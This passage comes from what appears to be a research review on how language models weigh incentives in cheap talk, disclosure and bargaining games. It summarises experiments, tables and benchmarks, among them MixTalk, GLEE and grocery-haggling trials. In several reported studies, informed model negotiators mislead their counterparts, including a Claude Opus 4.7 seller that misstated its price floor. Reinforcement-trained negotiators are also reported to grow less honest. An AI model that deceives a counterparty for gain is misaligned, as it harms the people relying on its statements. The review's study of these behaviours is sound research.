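λ × (the listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's reward),

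where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. A rational listener considers when such a speaker would make the recommendation. A selfish speaker with a large commission would make it whether or not the product was good, so it says little about the product. The same words from a caring friend with nothing to gain say a lot.

In one experiment, the models rated recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine. The recommendations came from sixteen speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four levels of payment. The researchers also asked each model how trustworthy the speakers were and how strong their incentives were, then calculated how a rational listener with those views would rate the recommendations.

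| Model | Correlation with the rational listener |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 |
| o1 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |

The large chat models clearly adjusted for motive. The three reasoning models did worse, but they were limited to 750 output tokens (a few hundred words), which may have cut their reasoning short. This is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes models less vigilant. DeepSeek-R1's score also depended heavily on its role. It scored 0.79 when the speaker advised it directly and −0.14 when the speaker advised a user it was helping.

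The researchers then used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. For GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B, the correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. Long, distracting transcripts seem to be part of the problem, since the benchmark generally fitted better for the shortest ones. But incentives also varied less in this experiment, because every YouTube channel had a sponsor, while the speakers in the first experiment ranged from unpaid to well paid. Less variation can lower the correlation even if the model is just as sensitive to incentives.

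Correlations also miss some kinds of credulity. A model that overrated every recommendation by the same amount would still score 1.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) contrasts credulity with the opposite error, overcautiousness, in which receivers give messages too little weight because of risk aversion or general distrust. Newer models show signs of this in *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one informed agent can warn three others about a "death room". In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, many of the others voiced doubts about the warnings, including 84 percent of Claude Opus 5 agents and 65 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Of the agents who voiced doubts, 44 percent entered the room, compared with 21 percent of the rest.

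The receivers' doubt may have been rational even though they did worse by ignoring a true warning, because they didn't know that they were in an honest run. Similarly, when an internship is the best offer given what an employer knows, the employer still looks too cautious if the student turns out to be excellent. To tell whether the receivers doubted too much, we would need to know how often warnings were false across all runs and how much the receivers stood to lose by obeying a false one.

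*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models in a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and chooses which to state and whether to lie. The receiver can pay to check some of them and then estimates them all. In the 12-fact games, the five models rejected claims with 42 to 56 percent of the total importance weight. True claims that they rejected made up 5 to 22 percent, so most of the rejected weight belonged to false claims. Checking helped the receivers identify false claims because they didn't have to rely on the sender's motives alone.

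As a receiver, GPT-4.1-mini made good estimates in these games, about as accurate as those of the other models, but it still chose badly. Its average payoff was −0.20, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for the others, because it spent far too much on checking.

### When silence is bad news

If senders can prove what they know, the receiver has to interpret silence as well. Suppose job applicants have a test score of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. They can show a certificate of their score for free or say nothing, but they can't forge the certificate. The employer pays a salary equal to the score it expects.

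If nobody shows a certificate, the employer pays everyone 2. An applicant with a 3 can do better by showing it. Once those applicants show theirs, the silent ones have a 1 or a 2, and the employer pays them 1.5. Now an applicant with a 2 gains by showing the certificate, which leaves only applicants with a 1 silent. The employer therefore pays 1 to anyone who stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

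The argument holds only if employers are sceptical and disclosure is cheap. Suppose showing the certificate costs 0.6. Applicants with a 3 still show it, since 2.4 is better than 2. Those with a 2 would get 1.4 by showing it, so they stay silent and get 1.5. Silence is now only mildly bad news, and an employer who assumed the worst would underestimate half of the silent applicants.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested a disclosure game with 324 people at a Harvard laboratory. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it for free or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In equilibrium, every sender with a 2 or higher reveals it, and receivers guess 1 after silence.

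Senders revealed a 4 or 5 more than 90 percent of the time, but a 2 only 44.5 percent of the time. Because some senders hid a 2 or 3, it was reasonable to guess that a hidden number was slightly above 1. But receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average, which was too high. In a version with numbers up to 10, they guessed 3.42, though the hidden numbers averaged 2.62. Receivers in the main games earned roughly a tenth less than they would have with the best available guesses.

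Much of the receivers' error came from misjudging what senders would do. In one group without feedback, receivers said they thought 28 percent of senders with a 2 revealed it, when about 43 percent did. They therefore expected too many 2s among the silent senders, and their guesses broadly followed their beliefs. Some receivers, however, guessed wrongly even when they had seen the number. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't reduce their percentage losses. With feedback after every round, the overestimates had almost disappeared by the last 15 rounds.

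Receivers also made the mistake despite two changes that might have made the logic easier to see. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, let pairs of receivers discuss their guesses in a chat for up to 60 seconds. For another group, they described the game as restaurants choosing whether to display their hygiene ratings. Neither change made receivers significantly more sceptical.

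We found no study that puts LLM receivers in this game. MixTalk comes closest. Its "pessimism" score measures how far a receiver's estimates of omitted facts fall below the prior average, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 in the 12-fact games. The scores don't cleanly measure scepticism, because the prompt told receivers to use the prior if they had no relevant information. Every claim also came with a deduction from the sender's payoff, so a sender could have an innocent reason to omit a fact, like the applicant who hides a 2 to save 0.6.

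Mahmud and colleagues also ran one version in which the receiver could see whether each stated fact was true, and another in which it could check nothing. With a Grok 4.1 Fast sender and a GPT-5-mini receiver, pessimism was higher when nothing could be checked. The unravelling argument suggests the opposite, since silence is the strongest sign of bad news when proof is available. However, claims were free only in the version without checking, so senders there had one fewer innocent reason to stay silent. A direct test would give an LLM the 1-to-5 game with free disclosure and no advice about the prior, and ask which senders it expects to stay silent.

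### Simulated people and rational receivers

Researchers may also want an LLM to respond as a person would, mistakes included. This is what Cheng and colleagues were aiming for with the Old Bailey trials. They gave models equations that describe how people depart from Bayes' rule. One of them, named after the economist David Grether, can be written as

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α.

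For the recommendation letter, the likelihood ratio is 2, because an excellent student is twice as likely as a weak one to get a letter, and the prior odds are 1/2. With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the posterior is 1/2. With α = 0 and β = 1, the prior has no effect and the posterior is 2/3, as it was for the employer who forgot that most students are weak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the employer underreacts to the letter and the posterior is only 0.41.

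Another equation pulls the Bayesian posterior towards a fixed reference belief. When the prompt asked GPT-5 to update this way, its first-round conviction rates fell from 22 and 87 percent, under the Bayesian prompt, to 2.5 and 26 percent. The same change had little effect on GPT-OSS-120B, also a large model, whose rates went from 56 and 94 percent to 50 and 98 percent.

Small models followed the equations poorly before the researchers trained them by rewarding stated beliefs close to the equations' answers. On parameter values outside the training range, the average error fell from 0.24–0.28 to 0.17–0.23.

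To test whether following an equation helps a model predict real decisions, Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's equation to the verdicts in each court session and gave the models the fitted values. With these values, the stronger models matched the historical verdicts about 5 to 9 percent better than when they were asked to adopt a judge's persona. Part of the gain may come from the information about past verdicts that the fitted values contain.

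A response that accurately simulates a person can be a poor move in the game. If a real employer ignores the prior and offers a one-year contract, an accurate simulation predicts that offer, but a model playing for itself would have a regret of 0.125 if it made the same offer.

The prediction is still useful to a sender. In the original hiring game, an employer who ignores the prior has a posterior of 1/(1 + η) after a recommendation, which never falls below 1/2, so the professor can recommend almost everyone and earn close to 1 instead of 2/3. Cheng and colleagues found a related benefit when they trained small models as senders. Senders trained against a mixture of simulated receivers produced 2.5 to 12 percent more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian receivers, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini.

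### Refusing a profitable recommendation

An employer can get all three steps right and still deliberately refuse a profitable recommendation. Suppose the only options are again to hire or refuse, and the professor commits to η = 0.3. An employer who follows the recommendations then earns 0.133 per student. In a one-shot game, an employer who refuses gives up this payoff and gains nothing in return, because the professor has no later choice that the refusal could influence. Refusing loses nothing only at η = 1/2, where the employer is indifferent.

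If the game is likely to continue, refusing can increase the employer's expected total payoff. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. An employer who always accepts η = 0.3 expects a total of 0.133/0.1 = 1.33. If one refusal makes the professor honest from then on, the employer gets nothing now but expects 0.9 × 0.333/0.1 = 3 afterwards. If the refusal fails and the employer goes back to accepting, it expects 0.9 × 1.33 = 1.2. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 7 percent chance of working.

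The threat of refusal can produce honesty in repeated cheap talk. A professor with a weak student gains 1 by getting that student hired. If the employer then discovers the lie and ignores every later letter, the professor loses the 1/3 per round that honesty would have earned, which is worth 3 in total at the same 90 percent chance of continuing. Honesty is at least as good as lying when that chance is 75 percent or higher. The employer can carry out the threat because ignoring the letters is a return to babbling.

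This threat is weak because carrying it out hurts the employer too. After a lie, both players would be better off agreeing to forget it, and a professor who expects this has less to fear from lying. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies infinitely repeated games in which the receiver has no source of information besides the sender. If the players can renegotiate in this way, the receiver always gets less than the best payoff it could get if threats were never renegotiated.

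*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes a seller who privately knows a product's quality and talks to a buyer for a fixed number of rounds. The seller can tell the truth to build a reputation or lie for a quick sale. If both players are purely self-interested and know which round is the last, the seller has no reputation to protect in that round, so a buyer who would not buy on the prior alone should ignore what the seller says. The seller then gains nothing from being honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

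Comparing refusals in early rounds with those in the last round also helps distinguish threats from mistakes. A receiver that refuses profitable messages early on but accepts them in a known final round may be bargaining, while one that refuses just as often in the final round is probably miscalculating or pursuing a goal other than its payoff. The 87-setting experiment lacks this comparison, which makes o3's refusals harder to interpret.

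## Bargaining when one side knows more

In a price negotiation both sides make offers, whereas an employer who receives a letter can only respond to it. Either side may also know the other's limit. Suppose two people are bargaining over a kilogram of rice. The seller can sell it on the open market for $1, and the buyer can buy the same rice there for $2. These are their reservation prices. Any price in between makes both better off, so there is a surplus of $1 to divide. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) use this example in *Used Car Salesbots?* to introduce an experiment in which the side that knew less got the better price. They conclude that LLMs don't exploit an informational advantage as they should according to game theory. It is harder to say whether the models made a mistake, because that depends on what the other side would have done.

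### What theory predicts

The Nash bargaining solution, which made the professor fully honest in the hiring game, splits the surplus on the rice equally. At a price p, the buyer gains 2 − p and the seller gains p − 1. The product of their gains is

(2 − p)(p − 1) = 0.25 − (p − 1.5)²,

which is largest at $1.50, halfway between the reservation prices. John Nash derived the solution from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, for example that players in identical positions get the same and that no available gain goes unused. It doesn't describe how the players bargain, or what a self-interested player would do under any particular rules.

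Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed one set of bargaining rules in 1983. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller an asking price, and neither sees the other's number. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they do not trade.

If both players know both reservation prices, every price from $1 to $2 is an equilibrium of this game. If the seller will ask $1.80, the buyer's best response is to bid exactly $1.80, and if the buyer will bid $1.80, the seller's best response is to ask $1.80. The same is true of $1.10, so the rules alone don't select the midpoint, $1.50.

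If each player knows only its own reservation price, the buyer has a reason to bid below that price and the seller has a reason to ask above it. Suppose each price could be anything from $0 to $3, with all values equally likely. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer with reservation price v bids 2v/3 + 0.25, and a seller with reservation price c asks 2c/3 + 0.75. For the rice, that means a bid of $1.58 and an asking price of $1.42, so the players trade at $1.50. But if the seller's reservation price were $1.50, the seller would ask $1.75 and the sale would fail, although both could have gained. Players in this equilibrium trade only when the surplus is at least $0.75, and they miss about 16 percent of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that when both reservation prices are private and might not leave room for a deal, no voluntary procedure can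 guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

When only one side knows both prices, the result depends on who makes the offers. Suppose the seller knows both, while the buyer thinks the seller's price is equally likely to be anything from $0.50 to $1.50. If the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of p, the seller accepts with probability p − 0.50, so the buyer's expected gain is (2 − p)(p − 0.50), which is largest when p is $1.25.

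| Who makes the only offer | Offer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller, who knows both prices | $2.00 | 0 | $1.00 |
| The buyer, who doesn't know the seller's price | $1.25 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| The buyer, if it did know the seller's price | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0 |

The player who makes the offer gains a lot from knowing the other side's limit. But even an uninformed buyer who makes the only offer takes most of the surplus here, at the risk of losing the sale if the seller's price is above $1.25. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite two models from the 1980s in which the informed side gets most of the surplus, either by making take-it-or-leave-it offers or by delaying to show that its position is strong. They note that the rules in those models are related to those in their own experiment but not the same.

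### Five models haggle over groceries

The experiment extends the simultaneous-offer game to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and the seller submit a price and a short message. They trade at the midpoint as soon as the bid reaches the asking price, and both get zero if it never does. The goods were ten cheap groceries, including rice, bananas and soap. The same model played both sides, and each model played 80 trials in each of four conditions: both sides knew both prices, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. A player who didn't know the other's price was told the range it came from.

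Between 97.5 and 100 percent of trials ended in a deal. Deals were easy to reach because the seller's and buyer's price ranges never overlapped. For rice, the seller's price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so $2.10 suited both in every trial. Even an uninformed player could work this out from the prompt, so the difficulty that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified doesn't arise.

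The table shows the seller's advantage, which is the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. At −0.41, the buyer gets about 70 percent of the surplus and the seller 29 percent, with the rest lost to failed deals.

| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Neither knows the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.06 |
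| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

In all five models, the uninformed side got more, whether it was buying or selling. The only weak case is Qwen3.5-9B as an informed seller, which trailed by 0.17, hardly more than the 0.14 by which its sellers trailed when both sides knew everything.

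The offers show how this happened. Miceli-Barone and colleagues expressed each offer as the share of the surplus that the player was demanding for itself. A demand above 1 means a price that the other side could never profitably accept. Adding their published differences to the averages under full information gives the following picture across the five models:

| Player | Opening demand | Total concession | Last demand |
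|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed buyer | 1.29 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Informed seller | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Uninformed seller | 1.46 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Informed buyer | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Uninformed players typically opened about a fifth of the way into the other side's possible range, measured from the end that favored them. A rice buyer, for example, would bid about $1.38. Uninformed buyers opened beyond the opponent's true limit in 66 percent of trials and uninformed sellers in 71 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides knew both prices. Informed players made slightly less demanding opening offers than they did under full information, and much less demanding final offers.

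Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed player's ignorance to a commitment to a tough position, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. The comparison fits the opening offers better than the later bargaining, when uninformed players conceded more than informed ones. Part of what they conceded only brought their demands back to a level the other side could accept.

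### What they told each other

An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, rated the informed player's honesty about its own limit and the uninformed player's credulity, both from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means an outright lie, 1 means misleading claims, and 2 means keeping quiet about anything that would hurt the speaker's interests. When only one side was informed, its average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32 told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30. The loaf sold for $2.30, which gave the seller 74 percent of the surplus.

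The uninformed players' average credulity was between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means that a player evaluates claims critically and 3 means that it tends to trust them. These players got the better deals, although acting on that trust should have led to worse ones. A polite reply to a dubious claim may look trusting to a judge even when the player ignores the claim in its next offer.

To check GPT-5.2's judgments, the researchers had a second model, GLM 5.2, score all the trials again. The two judges ranked the study's 16 experiments by honesty almost identically (a correlation of 0.98). On a sample of 640 trials that Claude Fable 5 also judged, GPT-5.2 called 3 percent of sellers outright liars, GLM 5.2 called 13 percent and Fable 5 called 25 percent. One of the researchers also rated 20 trials, most of them chosen because the judges disagreed, and matched GPT-5.2's score exactly in 27 percent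 of cases and Fable 5's in 56 percent. The finding that informed players mislead therefore looks solid, and GPT-5.2's scores probably understate how much they do. The finding that uninformed buyers are credulous is weaker, because GLM 5.2 rated them slightly below 2 for three of the five models.

Language explains only part of the price difference. Removing the messages from games between copies of GPT-5.2 roughly halved the uninformed buyer's advantage but hardly changed the uninformed seller's.

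### Was conceding a mistake?

The comparison with theory doesn't settle this, because the Nash solution is a benchmark for a fair agreement and the models from the 1980s describe different games. In the simultaneous-offer game, a division that favours the uninformed side can be an equilibrium. For example, if an uninformed buyer is going to bid $1.36 for the rice, a seller with a reservation price of $1 does best to ask for $1.36, however much the seller knows.

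The informed players' final demands were close to the best response to their opponent's last offer. A trade occurs when the two demands add up to 1 or less, and the midpoint rule splits anything left over equally. The best response to a final demand of 0.64 is therefore 0.36. Informed sellers ended at 0.32 on average and received about 0.34, a regret of 0.02. Informed buyers had a regret of about 0.03. These are averages, so larger misses in individual trials could cancel out.

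The uninformed buyer's last offer wasn't fixed in advance. The buyer came down from 1.29 to 0.64, and might have come down further if the seller had held firm. Waiting carried no penalty before the sixth round, yet the models reached agreement after 2.3 to 4.8 rounds on average. An informed seller who insisted on half the surplus until the end would average more than 0.34 if the buyer gave in more than about 68 percent of the time (0.34 ÷ 0.5). Nobody has measured how often the buyer would give in.

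To test whether the informed LLM seller was right to concede, one could keep the LLM buyer and replace the seller with a simple program that holds out for half. If the program earns more than the LLM seller did against the same buyer, counting failed deals as zero, conceding was not a best response. The reverse test keeps the informed LLM and gives it two scripted buyers who open with the same low bid. One never goes above a fixed price, while the other raises its bid each round. The seller's best reply is to settle for the first buyer's maximum but wait for the second to bid higher. The seller would need to know which script it faced, or play it often enough to learn, because otherwise a wrong concession could be a reasonable guess. Miceli-Barone and colleagues leave scripted opponents to future work.

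The instructions also matter, because the prompt gave each player a reservation price and a persona but never told it to maximise its profit. In its persona, the rice seller aims to stay competitive with supermarkets "while making a modest profit", so a seller who accepts a third of the surplus is arguably following instructions.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off. The reward was the model's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. In the simplest version, its opponent was a fixed, untrained copy of the model.

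A trained buyer who knew both prices gained 0.34 to 0.37 more of the surplus than an untrained one against the same seller in the same scenarios. The untrained buyer's regret against that seller was therefore at least 0.34, because the trained buyer's strategy earned at least that much more. This result doesn't carry over to the five larger models. Untrained Qwen3-8B didn't share their pattern, since its sellers got more of the surplus than its buyers whichever side was informed.

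Training the sellers raised the price by 0.35 of the surplus with one algorithm and 0.47 with the other, but lowered their deal rates by 13 and 28 percentage points, respectively. With the more aggressive algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyers would have done better to buy elsewhere.

The trained models also became less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. Informed buyers' honesty scores fell by about 0.35, and informed sellers' by 0.44 and 0.72. The price effects had the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000. It is less clear that the models made more money because they lied. When the researchers removed the messages, one trained buyer lost nearly all of its price advantage, but the buyer trained with the other algorithm lost none. Without messages, the aggressive seller kept its high prices but rarely closed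 a deal. Its deal rate fell from 63 to 2.5 percent when only the buyer knew both prices.

When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it didn't settle on an equal split. Prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, and fewer trades went through. In one condition, the share of the surplus that the two sides captured together fell from 90 percent to 83 percent.

### When knowing the other side's limit pays

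*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tests ten recent models in several markets and reaches a different conclusion about who benefits from information. In its bargaining game, a buyer and a seller take turns sending messages, up to a limit of two, four or six. The last message can only accept or reject, so the two-message version is an ultimatum game. The prompt tells each player to maximise its own payoff and says that it gets nothing extra for fairness or agreement.

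When the game allowed two messages and the seller went first, telling the seller both prices raised the seller's gain in all ten models, compared with telling both players only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer went first, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. The take-it-or-leave-it example predicts this, because a player who can only accept or reject has no use for the other side's limit.

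The rule that both sides bid at once can't fully explain the opposite result for groceries. Erdogan and colleagues also ran an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, and matched pairs trade at the midpoint. Giving one side exact information raised its share in all four models they tested. One difference is that the auction has a single round, so an extreme offer risks losing the trade. An uninformed player with six rounds can open with an extreme offer and back down later. The competition between traders and the instruction to maximise payoffs could also matter.

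Giving both players full information made the bargaining outcomes more lopsided in some models. The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus when the players reached an agreement.

| Model and message limit | What both players know | Seller starts | Buyer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages | That a profitable price exists | 69% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages | Both prices | 97% | 0.4% |
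| GPT-5.1, six messages | Both prices | 75% | 33% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Both prices | 99% | 17% |

Erdogan and colleagues score each outcome by the product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and a failed deal scores 0. By this measure, information can make outcomes worse even when it leads to more agreements. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 percent but cut the average score of those agreements from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94–6 split.

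All the message limits are even numbers, so the player who starts also makes the last offer. Waiting carries no penalty, so when both prices are known, a self-interested starter can hold out for that last offer and demand almost everything, whether the limit is two messages or six. GPT-5.1's 97 percent is therefore close to equilibrium play, and so is the other side's decision to accept the remaining 3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. The researchers count that as an improvement, but it also moves play away from the equilibrium. It could still be a best response if the other copy would have rejected a lopsided final offer.

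GPT-5.1 seems to have used the deadline to demand more. With six messages and full information, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached a last offer, and in 13 of those the player making it demanded more than before. When the players knew only that a profitable price existed, just five negotiations reached a last offer, and in two of those the player making it demanded more.

### Deals, surplus and fairness

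Many studies judge how well language models bargain by how often they reach a deal or how much they gain together. Neither measure shows whether either model chose well, and a player who accepts every offer will raise both. When two players trade a single item, their total gain is the same at any price. If a seller who values rice at $1.00 sells it for $1.01, the pair still achieves the full gain, but the seller gets only one cent of it.

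Some agreements are plainly mistakes. Erdogan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 loss-making offers in 270 negotiations, in one case agreeing to pay $55 for something worth $41.40 to it. In 11 of the 13 cases, it wrote in its explanation that it should reject the offer. A safeguard blocked these deals, which would otherwise have counted as agreements.

A player's payoff can also rise while the joint surplus falls. In a barter game in the same study, Erdogan and colleagues compared pairs who knew each other's exact values with pairs who knew only which goods the other preferred. In markets where the second player had more room to exploit the first, knowing exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's gain as second player by 11 percentage points of the largest possible total and cut its gain as first player by 22. The second player gained at the first player's expense, and the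 pair's total fell. In the auction, knowing exact values led nearly all the models to ask for more and bid less, so profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5's realised gains fell from 95 to 64 percent of the maximum.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that different types of player can achieve similar total gains while behaving differently. Groups of three traded coloured chips whose values were partly private. Each group contained only one type of player: people (216 in total), LLMs from May 2024 (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro), or programs that updated their beliefs about the others by Bayes' rule and proposed the trade with the highest expected payoff. In the version with three colours, the Bayesian programs captured 80 percent of the possible gains, GPT-4o 62 percent, people 59 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42 percent.

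GPT-4o and the human players look similar by this measure, but they traded differently. Human proposers gained an average of $1.21 per accepted proposal, compared with $0.44 for GPT-4o and $3.17 for the Bayesian programs.

A group's total score does not show how generous a seller was. Suppose a player has ten blue chips, each worth $0.20 to it and $0.90 to the buyer, and green chips are worth $0.50 each to everybody. Selling all the blue chips creates a total gain of $7. If the seller asks for five green chips in return, it gains $0.50 and the buyer gains $6.50. If it asks for ten, it gains $3 and the buyer gains $4. Against a buyer who accepts any profitable trade, asking for five has a regret of at least $2.50, but the group's score is the same.

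The Bayesian programs assume that others accept any trade that benefits them at all, which is true of their own copies. People often turn down offers they find unfair, so the same strategy might do much worse against them. Because Qian and colleagues never mixed player types, we can't tell from their totals which type would do best against a given opponent.

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that covers price negotiation, alternating offers over a sum of money, and repeated persuasion by cheap talk. The latest version contains about 80,000 games between 13 models from 2024 and early 2025, plus games between these models and 3,405 people. It scores each outcome for efficiency, fairness and self-gain, the player's own payoff.

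In price negotiation, a game counts as fully efficient if the item sells at any price that benefits both sides, or stays unsold when no such price exists. Efficiency rose by roughly 7 to 13 percentage points when the models knew each other's valuations. This is good evidence that information helps models find deals, but efficiency doesn't measure which side gets the better deal.

The fairness score counts a failed deal as perfectly fair, so a player who refuses every offer gets a perfect score. A completely one-sided sale can also score highly. If the item is worth $100 to the seller and $120 to the buyer, a price of $100 gives the seller no gain but still scores 0.96, because the formula compares the $10 gap from the midpoint with the general price level rather than with the $20 surplus.

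In the alternating-offers game, telling each player how patient the other was lowered fairness by 3 to 4 points. This could mean they played better. Rubinstein's solution gives a patient first proposer with a discount factor of 0.95 about 83 percent of the money against an opponent whose factor is 0.8, so a player who recognises the other's impatience should demand more than half.

Self-gain comes closest to measuring good play. By this measure, people in the study did better than every model when they proposed first in alternating offers and worse than every model when they responded. In price negotiation they did worst in both roles. A model's opening offer correlated at 0.63 with its final payoff against a person, compared with 0.18 when a person opened against a model. Shapira and colleagues suggest that human responders anchor on the first offer. But the correlation would also be high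 if human responders accepted sooner, because accepting an opening offer makes it the final split.

A model's performance also depended on its opponent. Mistral Large ranked eleventh of the 13 models as first proposer in alternating offers, but it was the best choice against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest responder. GLEE has since become a live contest in which the opponents change while an agent plays. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) uses the contest to study repeated pressure on a mixed pool of agents and people, and notes that the theoretical solutions don't specify how such a pool will react.

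## From reading the opponent to choosing an action

A seller who concedes too much may have misjudged how much the buyer would pay, or may have judged the buyer correctly and still chosen a poor response. A seller who follows a fixed habit will also sometimes arrive at the right price. Researchers therefore have to examine the steps that lead to a language model's move to find out whether it comes from reasoning about the opponent's incentives.

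### Four abilities

In the cheap-talk version of the hiring game, an employer who reasons its way to the right decision does four things:

1. It states the professor's payoffs, which are 1 for every student hired, whatever the quality.
2. It predicts what the professor will do, which is to recommend everyone.
3. It calculates the best response. Hiring has an expected payoff of −1/3 and refusing has a payoff of 0.
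4. It plays that response, and refuses even when the letter is enthusiastic.

A model can fail at any one of these and still manage the other three. It can also have an ability and not use it. For example, the advisers that could name the equilibrium intervals after a hint otherwise revealed nearly everything.

Most experiments that separate these steps use matrix games, in which both players choose simultaneously from a short list of actions and a table gives the payoffs. These games have no message and usually no hidden state. They test the third and fourth abilities well, because they require the same comparison of expected payoffs that an employer with a posterior makes. They are less informative about the first two. Against an opponent with fixed habits, a model can predict the next move from past moves and ignore the opponent's payoffs, whereas a receiver in one-shot cheap talk can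 rely only on the incentives.

In some matrix games, a player can choose the best action without predicting the opponent's move. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random for games with two actions, A and B. If the payoffs are independent, one action earns more than the other against either of the opponent's moves in half of all games. In the example they print, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is the better choice whatever the opponent does.

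### Checking the action against the stated belief

The consistency rule in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (August 2026) isolates the last two abilities because it tests only whether an action is a best response to the model's stated belief.

In one of the four games, each player picks a whole number from 50 to 70 and earns that number. A player whose number is exactly 2 below the opponent's earns a bonus of 24, and one whose number is exactly 1 below earns a bonus of 8. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 70. A player at each higher level picks a number 2 lower, so a level-5 player picks 60.

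Suppose a model correctly predicts that a level-5 opponent will play 60. Playing 58 earns 58 + 24 = 82, while playing 59 earns 67 and playing 70 earns 70, so only 58 is consistent with the prediction. If the model miscounts the levels, expects 62 and plays 60, it is also consistent, but it earns 60 against the real opponent and has a regret of 22. A model that expects 62 and plays 58 happens to choose the best action against the real opponent, but that action is inconsistent with its prediction.

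Vague beliefs are harder to score because whether the model passes can depend on how phrases such as "probably" are converted into probabilities. If the model's belief gives 60 and 62 equal probability, its best choice is 60, which earns 72 on average, compared with 70 for 58. Once the probability of 60 exceeds about 0.54, the best choice is 58.

The researchers told four models how deeply their opponent reasoned, from level 0 to level 9. The table gives the range of scores across the four games.

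| Model | Exactly the right action | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 84–93% | 94–100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 87–91% | 89–100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71–89% | 81–97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41–54% | 91–100% |

These scores measure accuracy. To check consistency, the researchers plotted the depth of reasoning implied by each model's stated belief beside the depth implied by its action, and the two lines nearly coincide for all four models. Once the target depth passed 4, Sonnet 4.6 typically stopped one level short. It therefore predicted the wrong move, but each best response in its reasoning was correct, including its response to that prediction.

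The match between belief and action is probably somewhat overstated, because the comparison leaves out trials in which either number was unclear, and confused reasoning is more likely to be unclear. A model can also choose correctly in three of the games by repeating a fixed step, such as subtracting 2, without working out any payoffs. This shortcut fails in the fourth game, where the best responses run 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jump to 18. The models other than Sonnet 4.6 still chose correctly there in 71 to 87 percent of trials.

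The same rule would work for cheap talk. Some advisers reported the state plus their bias. An experimenter could ask them how they expected the receiver to interpret that number, then score the report against their answer.

### Accurate beliefs, poor moves

Sobotka and colleagues' May 2026 results look much worse. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose A with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate that probability from the LLMs' internal activations. A program then calculated the best response to the estimate.

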